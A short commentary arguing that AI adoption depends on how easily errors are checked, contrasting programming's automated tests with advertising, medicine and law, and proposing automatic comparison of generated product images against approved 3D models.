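The pace of AI adoption may depend more on how easily people can find errors than on how much damage the errors do. Bugs can be very expensive, yet programmers use AI heavily, partly because automated tests catch many mistakes in seconds. Advertisers have no equivalent test for whether a picture suits the brand or will sell the product. If ease of checking matters this much, advertising could fall behind fields where a computer can check the work but stay ahead of those where only an expert can, such as much of medicine and law. Advertisers would expand their use of AI sooner if software could reliably compare generated pictures of a product with its approved 3D model and reject every faulty one without human review.
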